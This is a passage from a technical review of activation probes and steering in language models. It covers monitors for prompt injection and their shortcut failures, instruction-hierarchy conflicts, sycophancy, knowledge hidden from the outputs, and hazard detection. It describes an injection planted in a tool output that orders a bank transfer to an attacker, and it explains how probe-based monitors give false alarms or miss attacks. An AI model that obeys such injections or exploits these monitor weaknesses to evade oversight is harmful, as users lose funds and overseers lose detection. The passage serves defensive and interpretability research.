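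Transfer between positions was also near chance. Probes trained at the end of the system message scored between 0.47 and 0.53 at later positions, and probes trained at later positions did no better at the end of the system message. A single decision should not be readable throughout the prompt, because the model has not yet processed the conflict when the system message ends. The failure to transfer is therefore compatible with later activations holding an actual decision, or holding the same information about the instructions in a different arrangement.

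Work on prompt injection provides some evidence for a more general signal. *Do Large Language Models Encode Instruction Overwrites?* reports linear probes that distinguish carrying out the original task from carrying out an injected instruction. The signal generalises across models, injection templates and the content of the injected commands, so it can't depend only on the wording of one template. But injections may share features that formatting conflicts lack, such as a sudden change of task, so this result does not show that there is a general signal for conflicts over tone or tense.

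### Conversation position as a stand-in for an injection

Probes for prompt injection show in more detail how a classifier can score well for the wrong reason. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tested six open models as agents in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates a bank, an office workspace, a Slack channel and a travel-booking service. The agent calls tools to complete a request, and an attacker has planted commands in some of the tool outputs. The probes' labels record whether an injection is present in what the agent has just read, not whether the agent obeys it.

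The usual test compares moments just after the agent has read an injection (the positive cases) with the other moments of the same attacked conversations (the negative cases). The two groups differ in the injection, but also in how far the conversation has progressed and how much text the agent has just read. To measure how well the last two differences alone separate the groups, Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers, none of them taken from the model's activations. Four describe the position in the conversation, such as the number of tool outputs so far, and three are text lengths. This classifier had an AUROC of 0.96–0.98 in applications it had trained on and 0.91–0.96 in new ones, while the standard probes scored 0.97–1.00. In an earlier study of a single web agent, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) found that metadata alone reached an AUROC of 1.000.

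This problem is called *shortcut learning*. A classifier learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not be the property its designers care about. Testing on new examples does not reveal a shortcut that is also in the test data. Every attacked conversation in the benchmark has injections at similar moments, so position separates the examples as well in testing as in training.

*Matched negatives* are harmless cases that share everything with the attack except the injected request. In one example from the paper, a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. In the attack, the file also contains a formatted block, signed in the user's name, that orders a transfer to the attacker's account. The attack's *clean twin* is the same step of the same task without the block. A *look-alike* keeps the block but replaces the order with a notice about a rescheduled meeting. The researchers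 checked the twins by inserting the injections into clean conversations for four of the models. In 85–89% of the pairs, this reproduced the attacked prompt token for token.

Against clean twins, the seven-number classifier fell to an AUROC of 0.65–0.75. The standard probes had a median of 0.87, so they had learned something about the injection itself. At the usual threshold, though, they raised an alarm on a median of 80% of clean twins and 98% of look-alikes. Kale and Vishwanath then added matched negatives to the training data, along with other moments from clean conversations and attacks written in plain text. To isolate the effect of the data, they trained the same logistic regression with and without these additions. The medians in familiar applications were:

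| Test case | Correct response | Flagged, standard data | Flagged, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | ignore | 59% | 17% |
| Look-alike | ignore | 95% | 11% |
| Harmless instruction to a human reader | ignore | 81% | 33% |
| Attack in plain text | flag | 97% | 96% |

Across the six models, false alarms fell from 41–80% to 4–27% on clean twins and from 92–98% to 3–16% on look-alikes. The kind of negative example mattered more than the number. In a separate comparison, adding clean twins lowered false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of clean moments from other points in the conversation lowered them only to 45%. Adding look-alikes removed most of the false alarms caused by formatting but left many caused by position.

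The remedy is incomplete. All the look-alikes in training used one attack format, and the improved classifier still flagged 49% of harmless notices in two other formats, down from 92%. Training on matched data also made the probes less likely to flag attacks in new applications, where they caught a median of 58% of plain-text attacks at the usual threshold, down from 89%. Because the benchmark reuses attacker accounts within an application, some of the success in familiar applications may come from recognising an account number.

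Kale and Vishwanath also trained a simple text classifier that counts words and word pairs in the latest tool output. With matched data, it separated attacks from clean twins with an AUROC of 0.99 in familiar applications, against 0.98 for the probe, so the activations added nothing there to what the text showed. The probe was better at catching plain-text attacks, and its threshold carried over better to new applications. For instruction conflicts, this means a metadata baseline is only a minimum. A word-counting classifier trained on the whole prompt would identify the two instructions and both styles without needing a list of them. It could not identify which instruction came from the developer, because the forward and reversed versions of a conflict contain the same two instructions. If it counted words separately in the system and user messages, it could make that distinction and would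 capture the combination of conflict and direction.

A good detector should also ignore edits that don't change a text's meaning. David and colleagues added an average of 3.3 typos to each message, such as a wrong neighbouring key or a full stop in place of a question mark. At a threshold that allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless messages, their linear probe's detection rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. In a separate check, an AI judge found that typos preserved the user's intent in 94.6% of pairs. The cause was mostly local. A single typo rotated the activation at its own token by 43° to 56° on average, but the effect fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. Their probe read the activation at the end of the user's message, where a late typo still has a large effect. Adding a short fixed text after the message and reading the activation there reduced the loss to 0.6 percentage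 points. The conflict probe on Llama-3.1-8B also reads the end of the prompt, so the exact wording of a task's last few words could affect its score without affecting which side wins.

### A text baseline that beat the probe

A probe can perform worse than a text baseline. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) tested whether activations contain information about a path that a model considers and rejects. The model, Gemma-4-31B, was given written rules for a small world, a graph with two opening moves, A and B, that led along separate branches to rewards. It had to name the better move. Using the activation just before the answer, a probe had to pick the state two steps along the rejected branch from six candidates. Each test paired two related worlds with different rejected branches, and the probe had to be right in both. Independent guessing would therefore succeed with probability 1/36, or about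 0.028.

Sion fixed the procedure in advance and ran the final test once, on 293 pairs. The probe's success rate was 0.020. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice of A or B, and traced no path through the graph, had a rate of 0.195. Even a probe with a rate of 0.15, about five times better than guessing, would have done worse than this baseline.

However, the failure is weak evidence about Gemma. Later checks showed that the probe could not reliably identify even states that the prompt linked directly to the chosen move, so it was probably too insensitive to find the rejected path. The comparison also favoured the baseline, which was given the move the model had made. A baseline for the instruction conflicts could not be given the model's choice, because that is the label to be predicted.

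In exploratory tests, a more sensitive probe identified the rejected state in both worlds 68.8% of the time. But each graph had only two states at that depth, one on the chosen branch and one on the rejected branch, so the probe could have used information about the path the model took and found the rejected state by elimination. A control that identified the chosen state and selected the other one succeeded 81.8% of the time.

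Sion responded by building pairs of worlds in which such indirect clues were useless. Both worlds had the same chosen move, the same candidates and the same activations representing them. They differed only in the rules that determined which rejected path continued to the reward. Any fixed decoder that sees only the shared items must give the same answer in both worlds, so it can be right in at most one, and its accuracy cannot exceed 0.5. The probe scored 0.521, which was not significantly above that limit (*p* = 0.18), though it passed two checks on its ability to recover information about the chosen branch. These pairs were also exploratory, and they limit what this probe could detect but do not show that the model lacks the information.

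The instruction-conflict experiment already contains data for a similar design. Each combination of conflict, direction and two styles has up to 50 prompts that differ only in the task. In some of these groups, the developer will win a few trials and the user the rest. Every trial in such a group has the same metadata, so no metadata baseline can beat 0.5, however many combined terms it includes. A probe that ranked the developer's wins above the user's within a group would be using information that the metadata lack. That information could still come from the task, since a request for money-saving tips is more likely to draw commands in reply than a question about photosynthesis. A text classifier trained on the tasks would measure how well the task alone predicts the winner.

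For a model like Llama-3.1-8B, many groups will contain no wins for the developer, so the test would need more tasks to produce enough mixed groups. Sampling several replies to the same prompt would not replace the extra tasks, because the activations before the reply are the same each time. A probe that reads them can estimate how likely each side is to win but cannot predict which side will win in a given sample.

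## Do the model's outputs already show what the probe finds?

A probe can outperform every text classifier without providing any information beyond the model's output scores, so the question is how much it adds to those scores.

### From activations to the answer

On a yes-or-no question, the final activation **h** fixes the logit margin *m*, whose sign fixes the answer:

**h** → *m* → answer.

Each arrow is a fixed calculation, so each step can keep or lose information about a label but never add any. A rule that predicts the label from the answer can also be used with the margin, because the margin's sign determines the answer. In the same way, a rule based on the margin can be used with the activation. The best possible prediction therefore cannot improve from left to right, but it can easily get worse. For example, margins of 3 and 1 both produce the answer YES, so if YES is correct more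 often at 3 than at 1, the answer has lost information that the margin contained.

By the same reasoning, a perfect reader of the prompt would not need the activations. Probes are useful because real readers are limited, and the model may already have computed something that a simple text classifier can't, such as whether a proof is correct. A trained probe can also be less accurate than the best possible predictor. One that reads a single token's vector at a middle layer may even do worse than the margin, because later layers can still bring in information from other tokens.

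The margin predicts the model's answer by construction, so comparing it with a probe is more informative when the label comes from outside the model, such as whether a proof is valid or which party ought to win.

### A model that always answers YES

Villuri and colleagues made this comparison with Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model. They gave it a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The other half differed from a valid conclusion by one change in meaning, usually an added or removed negation. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

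The arguments had 30 different logical structures. A linear probe trained on 29 of them and tested on the remaining one, with each structure held out in turn, reached an AUROC of 0.964. The margin, which requires no probe training, reached an AUROC of 0.887. It was above zero in every trial and averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero. If the margins followed a bell curve, the model would answer NO to about two in a million questions.

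When the researchers raised the margin required for a YES from 0 to about 2.93, accuracy rose from 50% to 81.0% on structures they had not used to choose the threshold. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well and required knowing only that half the conclusions were valid. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had nearly the same effect. It moved the average margin almost exactly to zero and raised accuracy to 81.4%, while the margin still ranked the trials in a similar order. When the model reasoned at length before answering, accuracy reached 90.2%. No threshold on the original margin could achieve that, so the reasoning probably added to the computation.

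The probe detected a judgment about the argument as well as the plausibility of the conclusion. With the premises removed from the input, a probe still reached an AUROC of 0.817, because some of the altered conclusions are implausible in themselves. But when the altered conclusions kept the same words and swapped who did what, the AUROC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

The results for larger models of the same family were:

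| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe (AUROC) | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Margin (AUROC) | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe's lead | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Accuracy, choosing between YES and NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, writing freely | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |

(The leads differ slightly from the rows above them because of rounding.)

The probe's lead over the margin nearly disappears in absolute terms, and at 8B its confidence interval barely excludes zero. This is partly a ceiling effect. At 8B the margin puts about 2.0% of valid–invalid pairs in the wrong order and the probe about 1.1%, so the probe still removes more than a third of the margin's errors. The 4B model answered 82 questions wrongly, and a probe gave the right verdict on 63.4% of them. Overall, the probe was only slightly more accurate than the model, at 95.0% compared with 93.2%, because it also made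 mistakes on questions that the model got right.

Villuri and colleagues found that the 0.6B model already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations towards YES before any instruction training, so the bias did not come from rewarding the model for agreeable answers. This weakens one argument for hidden knowledge, that training on human approval drives the answers away from the internal verdict.

### Miscalibrated, concealed and absent verdicts

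When a model's answers contain no information about what is correct, the margin and a probe together can show where the verdict was lost. In the example below, each activation has two numbers. The model's output weights use only the first, so the margin equals that number. Every margin is positive, so the model answers YES to all four questions in each row and gets two right.

| Case | Activations when YES is correct | Activations when NO is correct | AUROC of margin | AUROC of best linear probe |
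|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | (6, 1), (5, 2) | (3, 1), (2, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| Concealed | (3, 2), (2, 1) | (3, −1), (2, −2) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Absent | (3, 1), (2, −1) | (3, 1), (2, −1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A threshold of 4 makes every answer right in the *miscalibrated* case. No threshold helps in the *concealed* case, because the margins are the same for both groups. The second number separates the groups, but the output weights ignore it. In the *absent* case, the activations are the same in both groups.

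Qwen3-0.6B's logic checks were mostly miscalibrated, and a small part was concealed. As an example of an absent verdict, Villuri and colleagues described an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether the ant ended at a given position. The model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was almost nothing to recover. On paths of two or three moves, the figures were 0.587 and 0.704, so the model had worked out part of the answer, but much of that part did not show in the margin.

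The researchers also found a failure that fits none of the three cases. When the answers were arbitrary letters, "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 with one ordering of the options, which means it ranked nearly every pair backwards. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the margin contains the verdict but with the wrong sign.

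### The margin between "Hello" and "Greetings"

A model that consistently sides with the user looks like this backwards case. In one of the 41 instruction conflicts, the developer and the user disagree on whether the reply should begin with "Hello" or "Greetings". If the model always obeys the user, the margin between the two words always favours the user's word, so it predicts the developer's word with an AUROC of 0. A probe could easily predict the developer's word, but this would prove little, because the probe could detect the user's word and predict the other one.

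To use the three cases, researchers need trials in which the rightful winner varies while the model keeps siding with the user. They could add a sentence to half of the system messages that lets the user choose the greeting. The developer's word should then win where the rule is binding, and the user's where it is optional. The useful quantity is

*d* = (score of the developer's word) − (score of the user's word),

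and the user wins whenever *d* is below zero. The cases make different predictions:

- **Miscalibrated.** The developer loses more narrowly when the rule is binding. For example, *d* might be −1 and −2 under a binding rule, and −5 and −6 under an optional one. Adding 3 to the score of the developer's word would produce the right winner in all four trials, and worked examples in the prompt might have the same effect.
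- **Concealed.** The values of *d* are the same under both rules, say −3 and −5, but a probe can tell binding rules from optional ones. Adjusting the scores would not help. This result would give the hidden-knowledge interpretation its best support, and a monitor would need the activations to detect the mismatch.
- **Absent.** Neither *d* nor a probe separates the two kinds of trial. The model would have no linearly readable view of who should win, and developers would have to train it further or have it work out the ranking in writing.

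In the miscalibrated case, no single correction works for every system message, because the word that needs a higher score depends on the message. A developer whose system message always demands the same opening could still use a fixed correction. The concealed case also needs a control, because a probe might only detect the sentence that grants permission, which would be a presence signal. Researchers would have to test the probe on permissions in new wording, and on sentences that mention the user's choice without allowing it.

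The existing benchmark has no such permissions, because the developer should win every conflict trial. Its prompts would still allow two easier measurements. The greeting conflict has 50 tasks, 25 style pairings and two directions, which give 2,500 values of *d*. These would show how narrowly the developer lost each time, which counting replies can't do. For example, claiming absolute priority in the system message hardly changed how often Llama-3.1-8B complied, but *d* could have moved a long way without crossing zero. For all 41 conflicts, researchers could also train a classifier on the first token's scores, using the same outcome labels as the probe, and see how close it comes to 0.97.

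No published study of instruction conflicts appears to have made either measurement. Balp-Straffon and colleagues compared their probe with a metadata classifier and with shuffled labels, but reported no baseline that uses output scores. Zeng calculated how much each instruction contributed to the score of the first token, but did not compare the scores of the two competing openings.

Research on sycophancy has come closer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a method that reads the scores of the answer letters at the first generated token, then lets the model continue and checks which letter it writes. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) subtracts the score of the sycophantic answer from the score of the answer the model chose without the user's influence, and tracks the difference across layers and through ten segments of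 the model's reasoning. Both methods would work for the greeting conflict with few changes.

### Errors that output confidence misses

Activations can contain information that common measures of output confidence miss. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave four small models multi-step arithmetic problems with an error planted in an earlier step of the working. They tested one of the models both with and without extended reasoning. A linear probe detected the planted error with an AUROC between 0.985 and 0.997. The best of six measures of the model's uncertainty, such as how evenly the probability was spread over the next tokens, reached only 0.574 to 0.694. Without extended reasoning, the models never expressed doubt in their replies.

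The gap is large, but the comparison favours the probe, which was trained on labelled examples and used thousands of numbers, while each measure of uncertainty was a single untrained number. Much of the answer was also available from the text alone. When the vectors of all the tokens were averaged, a probe reached about 0.91 at layer 0, before the model had processed anything. That average depends only on how often each token occurs, so a classifier that counts tokens could do equally well.

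The same probe also failed to predict whether a planted error would lead to a wrong final answer on a problem the model could otherwise solve. In tests by Goel and colleagues, it scored between 0.47 and 0.53, no better than guessing. On Llama-3.1-8B, a measure based on the gap between the two most probable tokens did slightly better, at 0.62. A probe trained specifically on failures might improve on both, but the planted errors lowered accuracy by only a few points, so there are few failures to learn from.

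In the terms used for instruction conflicts, the probe found a presence signal that the confidence measures mostly missed, and no outcome signal.

### Sycophantic sentences and their wording

*Sycophantic Anchors* compares probes with the text that a model writes. Four reasoning models answered science questions after a conversation in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The researchers cut the reasoning off before and after each sentence, had the model finish it 20 times from each point, and compared how often it reached the correct answer. A sentence counted as a sycophantic anchor if including it lowered that share by more than a set amount. With the amount set at 20 percentage points, probes and a classifier based on word frequencies had these balanced accuracies:

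| Model | Probe | Word frequencies | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 91.9% | 76.7% | 15.2 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 75.2% | 72.3% | 2.9 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.0% | 74.4% | −0.4 points |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 67.2% | 75.9% | −8.7 points |

On the Llama model, the activations clearly contained information that word frequencies did not. But word frequencies are a weak text baseline because they ignore word order. Another language model reading the same reasoning might close some of the gap. The probe's deficit on Falcon may have arisen because Falcon combines two architectures and keeps part of its running memory outside the residual stream, where the probe could not read it. When the researchers kept only anchors with an effect of at least 50 points, the probe's lead on Qwen-7B rose to 5.1 points.

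The predictions explained between 48% and 74% of the variation in how strongly each model leaned towards the user, but they are not evidence of information beyond the outputs, because the quantity being predicted was a ratio of output probabilities. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which studies probes for sabotage and deception, describes results as mixed when probes are compared directly with monitors that have no access to activations.

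### Two scores or the whole vocabulary

A probe that outperforms a margin between two tokens may still not outperform the rest of the output. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed models simple scenes and asked questions such as whether the picture contained a blue sphere. They then tried to recover other facts about the object from different parts of the computation. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the balanced accuracies were:

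| Source | Shape of the object | Colour of the object |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Scores of "Yes" and "No" | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Scores of 30 to 40 leading tokens | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Activations, best layer | 1.00 | 0.85 |

The two answer scores contained almost no information about shape or colour, but a few dozen scores contained nearly as much about colour as the activations did. This is because the model computes its scores by multiplying the final activation by a fixed matrix with far more rows than the activation has entries. Someone who knows the matrix and has enough scores can generally solve for the activation. A complete set of scores then contains the same information as the final activation, and only earlier layers or other token positions could add to it.

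Commercial services usually reveal much less. When Fedzechkina and colleagues simulated access to only the 20 highest scores, accuracy on colour fell to between 0.37 and 0.48. Researchers who report concealment therefore have to specify which outputs they examined.

Whether the outputs show what the probe finds also depends on what the model is asked. *Silent Arbitration* reports that models often recognise incompatible demands when asked directly but rarely mention them while carrying out a task. A monitor without access to activations or scores can therefore ask a second question to elicit signs that the demands conflict, even if the original reply contains none.

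### Beyond one-word answers

The logic checks ended in one word, so a single margin decided the answer, but no single token decides most instruction conflicts. In one of Zeng's examples, the system message required English and the user demanded French. The model began with a long passage in French before drifting into English. A margin at the first token would have predicted that the user's instruction would clearly win.

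Even when an answer should be one word, the model may not write that word. The 8B model in the logic experiment did worse than the 4B model when writing freely, partly because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. Its margin still ranked the conclusions almost perfectly. Similarly, if a model refused to answer in a conflict over greetings, its scores for "Hello" and "Greetings" could have no bearing on the reply.

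When a model reasons before answering, the decision comes even later. Probes in *Sycophantic Anchors* predicted sycophantic anchors with only 55% to 68% accuracy at the end of the prompt, and with 73% to 78% accuracy by the end of the anchor sentence. In such models, the scores and activations before the first word may hold little information about the outcome, because the model has not yet done the reasoning that produces it.

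Longer answers also make it harder to find a fair baseline. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B detected false details in long texts with an AUROC of 0.902, compared with 0.462 for perplexity, a measure of how little probability the model assigned to its own words. On a set of trivia questions, the figures were 0.834 and 0.300. But reversing the sign of the perplexity score turns an AUROC of 0.300 into 0.700, so perplexity was fairly informative on those questions, in the opposite direction. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) uses a wider set of baselines, including sampling several answers to see whether their meanings agree and asking the model to check its own sentences.

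The finished text can be a stronger baseline for a probe than any of these scores. When Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions instead of judging them, ten simple features of the answer, such as its length and completeness, predicted whether the 4B model was correct with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which anyone could see without access to activations.

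For a conflict over a long reply, the closest equivalent to the margin is the share of sampled replies that follow the developer. A researcher could generate 20 replies to the same prompt, run the benchmark's checker on each, and use that share as a forecast. If the model always chooses its most probable token, one reply shows the outcome. A probe at the end of the prompt can't be more accurate than that reply, but it gives its forecast before the model has written anything and with much less computation.

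## Does the model use what the probe reads?

Even a probe that outperforms every text classifier and output score may read information that has no effect on the reply. Steering tests whether that information affects the reply.

### What steering can prove

In additive steering, the researcher chooses a direction **v** and a strength *α*, and replaces the activation **h** at one layer with

**h**′ = **h** + *α***v**

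while the model generates its reply. Take a toy probe with weights (1, −1), which predicts that the system wins whenever the score is above zero. The activation (3, 5) scores −2. Adding twice the direction (1, −1) gives (5, 3), which scores 2, so the probe now predicts a win for the system. The probe's verdict changes by construction, and the experiment tests whether the reply changes as well.

If pushing the activations along the probe's direction changes the model's choice, the direction can influence that choice. This doesn't show that the model normally relies on the direction. A large push can produce activations that no prompt would, and the later layers may respond to them in ways they don't in normal use.

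A failed steering experiment is also ambiguous, because the added vector may be too small, at the wrong layer or applied too late, or later layers may have another copy of the information. A failure is therefore informative mainly when the same code succeeds with a direction already known to work. A successful experiment needs a comparison with random vectors of the same length, because any large disturbance can change a reply.

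*Erasure* comes closer to testing normal use. With **v** scaled to length 1, the researcher removes whatever the activation contains along it:

**h**′ = **h** − (**v**·**h**)**v**.

If the model relies on the component that the probe reads, erasing that component should change the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts. But erasure also removes any other information the component carries.

### Steering four conflicts in Llama-3.1-8B

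Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on four of their 41 conflicts: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and opening with "Hello" or "Greetings". They ran each conflict in both directions, with 96 prompts per direction, which gave 768 generations per setting.

Strong steering can reduce a model to repeating itself, and an automatic checker may still classify the result as obedient. In one setting, the raw compliance rate was 0.276 although 98.3% of the outputs were repetition loops. The researchers therefore labelled each output for quality and counted only genuine text:

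genuine compliance = (genuine responses that follow only the system) / (all genuine responses).

They trained a logistic-regression probe for each conflict at layer 12, averaged the four directions, and scaled the average to length 1. The main results were:

| Direction added | Strength | Genuine compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.132 |
| Probe for a single conflict | 5 | 0.11–0.26 |
| Mean of the four probes | 5 | 0.395 |
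| Mean of the four probes | 7 | 0.530 |
| Covariance-corrected direction | not specified | 0.156 |

At strength 5, the fair point of comparison, the mean still did clearly better than the single probes. The mean's effect levelled off after strength 7, and repetition became severe at 10. Setting the component along the mean direction to a fixed value, instead of adding to it, gave almost the same peak, 0.522.

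The covariance-corrected direction separated the two outcomes best on these four conflicts, but steering along it barely raised compliance and caused refusals and repetition. A logistic-regression probe trained on all the conflicts together also steered less well than the mean, although the two directions were similar. Balp-Straffon and colleagues attribute its weaker steering to the conflicts with the largest activation differences, which dominated the probe's weights.

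They report no random direction as a control. The covariance-corrected direction partly serves as one, since it disturbed the text without producing much obedience. They also didn't steer with the probe that predicted outcomes with 0.97 accuracy, which read layer 26 and was trained on a much wider range of conflicts. The experiment therefore showed that steering at layer 12 can change the model's behaviour, but didn't test whether the model uses the signal at layer 26.

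### Obedience or a return to ordinary prose

The average of 0.530 hides large differences between conflicts. At the best strength, the published rates were:

| The developer asks for | Genuine compliance |
|---|---|
| Plain English (user wants JSON) | 0.85 |
| JSON (user wants plain English) | near zero |
| Present tense (user wants past) | 0.95 |
| Past tense (user wants present) | near zero |
| Bulleted or numbered list | 0.97 in one direction, above 0.65 in the other |
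| "Hello" or "Greetings" | 0.67 for "Greetings", above 0.65 for "Hello" |

(The paper identifies the tense directions only by letters. Their assignment here follows from an example in which steering moved the model away from the past tense.)

Balp-Straffon and colleagues treat the two rates near zero, for the JSON and tense conflicts, as a limit of the direction. Another possible explanation is that steering weakened the user's unusual request without strengthening the developer's. In both conflicts, the steered model mostly wrote plain English and avoided the past tense, regardless of who had asked for what. A model that ignored both parties and always wrote ordinary present-tense prose would score 1 with the requests assigned one way and 0 with them swapped, for an average of 0.5. The paper's overview diagram shows steering turning a reply into valid JSON, but the JSON conflict is one of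 the two cases that stayed near zero.

The other two conflicts, over the kind of list and the greeting, are better evidence of obedience. Neither option is an obvious default in either conflict, and the steered model followed the developer whichever option the developer asked for. In these conflicts, the steering direction did carry information about whose instruction should prevail in the reply.

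Unless the published numbers contain an error, the quality filter discarded more responses from the combinations where steering scored best. If all eight combinations had kept the same number of responses, the overall rate would be at least 0.59, but the reported rate is 0.530.

Some of the responses it kept are still poor evidence of compliance. In one example, the developer required the present tense, the user demanded the past tense, and the question was how to save money. At strength 5, the model replied, "You will not be able to find any practical ways to save money". The reply is in the future tense, which the checker accepts as present, and it doesn't answer the question. In another example, the model began with "Hello" as instructed, said that it couldn't engage in conversation, and then gave a much shorter explanation of photosynthesis than it had without steering.

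It is also unclear whether the mean has one general effect across conflicts or combines four effects, each specific to one conflict. If each probe affected only its own conflict, a probe that raised compliance there to 0.65 and left the other three conflicts at 0.132 would have an overall rate of 0.26, which is the top of the range for single probes. The JSON probe doesn't fit this explanation well, because its overall rate was only 0.113, below the unsteered rate, while the mean brought compliance in one direction of the JSON conflict to 0.85. Applying the mean to a fifth conflict would help settle the question. Balp-Straffon and colleagues leave the rest of their benchmark, and other models, for future work.

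### Why the best classifier can be a poor lever

A probe can classify well using a direction along which the groups barely differ, as long as activations vary little within each group. That direction can be very different from the best one for steering the model, which has to change whatever the later layers respond to.

Suppose each activation has two numbers. The system trials average (0.5, 0.05) and the user trials (−0.5, −0.05), so the mean difference is (1, 0.1). Within each group, the numbers vary independently and follow bell curves, with variances of 1 and 0.001. The mean-difference probe uses the weights (1, 0.1). The corrected probe divides each difference by its variance, which gives (1, 100). With a threshold halfway between the groups, a probe's accuracy is

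accuracy = Φ(*d*/2),

where *d* is the gap between the average scores divided by the standard deviation within a group, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. For the mean difference, *d* is about 1.01 and the accuracy about 69%. For the corrected probe, *d* is √11, or about 3.32, and the accuracy is about 95%. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. Here it is

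(1 × 1 + 0.1 × 100) / (√1.01 × √10,001) ≈ 0.11,

so the two directions are nearly perpendicular.

Suppose the reply's format depends mainly on how the later layers process the first number. Adding the full mean difference to a typical user activation turns it into a typical system activation, with both numbers at the system average. A step of about (0.001, 0.11) along the corrected direction also moves the probe's score by the full gap between the groups. This flips the probe's classification but hardly changes the first number, so the reply stays the same. A larger step doesn't help much, because a step of length 1 moves the first number by only 0.01 and the second by about 32 standard deviations, far outside anything the later layers normally receive. This could plausibly cause refusals and repetition.

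If the later layers relied on the second number instead, the corrected direction would be very effective for changing the model's behaviour. The mean difference is safer because it moves every number towards a typical value, whichever one the later layers use.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* treats the two directions as the ends of a single family controlled by a constant *λ*. In the toy case, adding *λ* to each variance before dividing produces such a family:

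| *λ* | Accuracy | Cosine with the mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 82% | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 71% | 0.75 |
| 1 | 69% | almost 1 |

Balp-Straffon and colleagues added only 0.000001, which keeps their corrected direction close to the classifier's end unless the variances are themselves tiny. They also measured how far the three kinds of probe pointed in the same direction at the last token of the prompt. The mean absolute cosines were:

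| Pair of directions | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference and corrected | 0.022 | 0.052 | 0.031 |
| Mean difference and logistic regression | 0.069 | 0.111 | 0.049 |
| Corrected and logistic regression | 0.296 | 0.334 | 0.367 |

For comparison, two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012. On Llama, the mean difference and the corrected direction were therefore almost unrelated, although both predicted the outcome well above chance. A flat boundary has only one perpendicular direction, so the three probes must have different boundaries that agree on most trials. Balp-Straffon and colleagues instead describe the three directions as perpendicular to the same boundary.

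This geometry may explain why the corrected direction failed, but not why the mean of four logistic-regression probes worked. The paper also does not report steering along the plain mean difference, the direction that should work best if this account is right.

### A vector that shortened replies for either party

Zeng also tried a different kind of direction on the same model, computed as the average activation on conflicts between a majority and a minority minus the average on conflicts between system and user. Llama-3.1-8B usually favours the majority, so Zeng hoped that adding this vector would make the model give the developer's instruction similar priority.

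The test question was "What is the capital of China?" In one version, the developer asked for fewer than five words and the user for more than 30. At high strengths, Zeng's vector shortened the reply, as the developer wanted, but so did a random vector of the same magnitude. When the two requests were swapped, Zeng's vector again shortened the reply, which now meant obeying the user, while the random vector did not shorten it.

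From these and other examples, Zeng concludes that the vector amplifies instruction following regardless of role. The word-count test also fits a simpler explanation, that the vector makes replies shorter. Under either explanation, the vector does not specifically strengthen the developer's authority. This failure provides little evidence about whether the model uses the outcome signal, because Zeng derived the vector by comparing two kinds of prompt, not trials with different winners. The vector could therefore reflect any difference between those prompts, including their wording and the position of the constraints.

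### A hazard probe and four attempts at correction

Medical questions have correct answers that don't depend on what the model writes, so a probe trained on those answers can give a different answer from the model's output. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 400 patient messages and case descriptions. Physicians had judged that 144 of them contained a hazard requiring action. Qwen2.5-7B caught 65 of these hazards (45.1%) in its replies, while a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%.

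Basu and colleagues report a gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and action, but they subtract the model's detection rate from the probe's AUROC, and the two measure different things. The probe's accuracy at its best layer was 96.25%, or 15 errors in 400 cases. Even if every error had been a missed hazard, the probe would have caught 129 of 144 hazards, or 89.6%. The original scoring also understated the model's detection rate, because it relied on searching for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed advice worded in the third person. With improved scoring, the model caught 72.9% of hazards. On comparable measures, the gap is therefore at least 16.7 points, which is still large.

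It is less certain that the probe reads the model's knowledge. A physician wrote half of the cases, and 66% of those contained hazards. The other half were real messages, and 6% of those contained hazards. A classifier that knew only which half a case came from would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe already reached 0.964 at the first layer recorded, before the model could have done much reasoning. Basu and colleagues do not compare the probe with a text classifier, so the wording of the cases could account for much of its success.

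They tried four ways to correct the missed hazards. One used a different model, Steerling-8B, which routes its computation through thousands of named medical concepts that researchers can switch on or off. Another used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a larger set of features, to raise the 20 features most associated with hazards. The other two were nearly the same intervention at neighbouring layers, each adding the average activation for caught hazards minus the average for missed ones.

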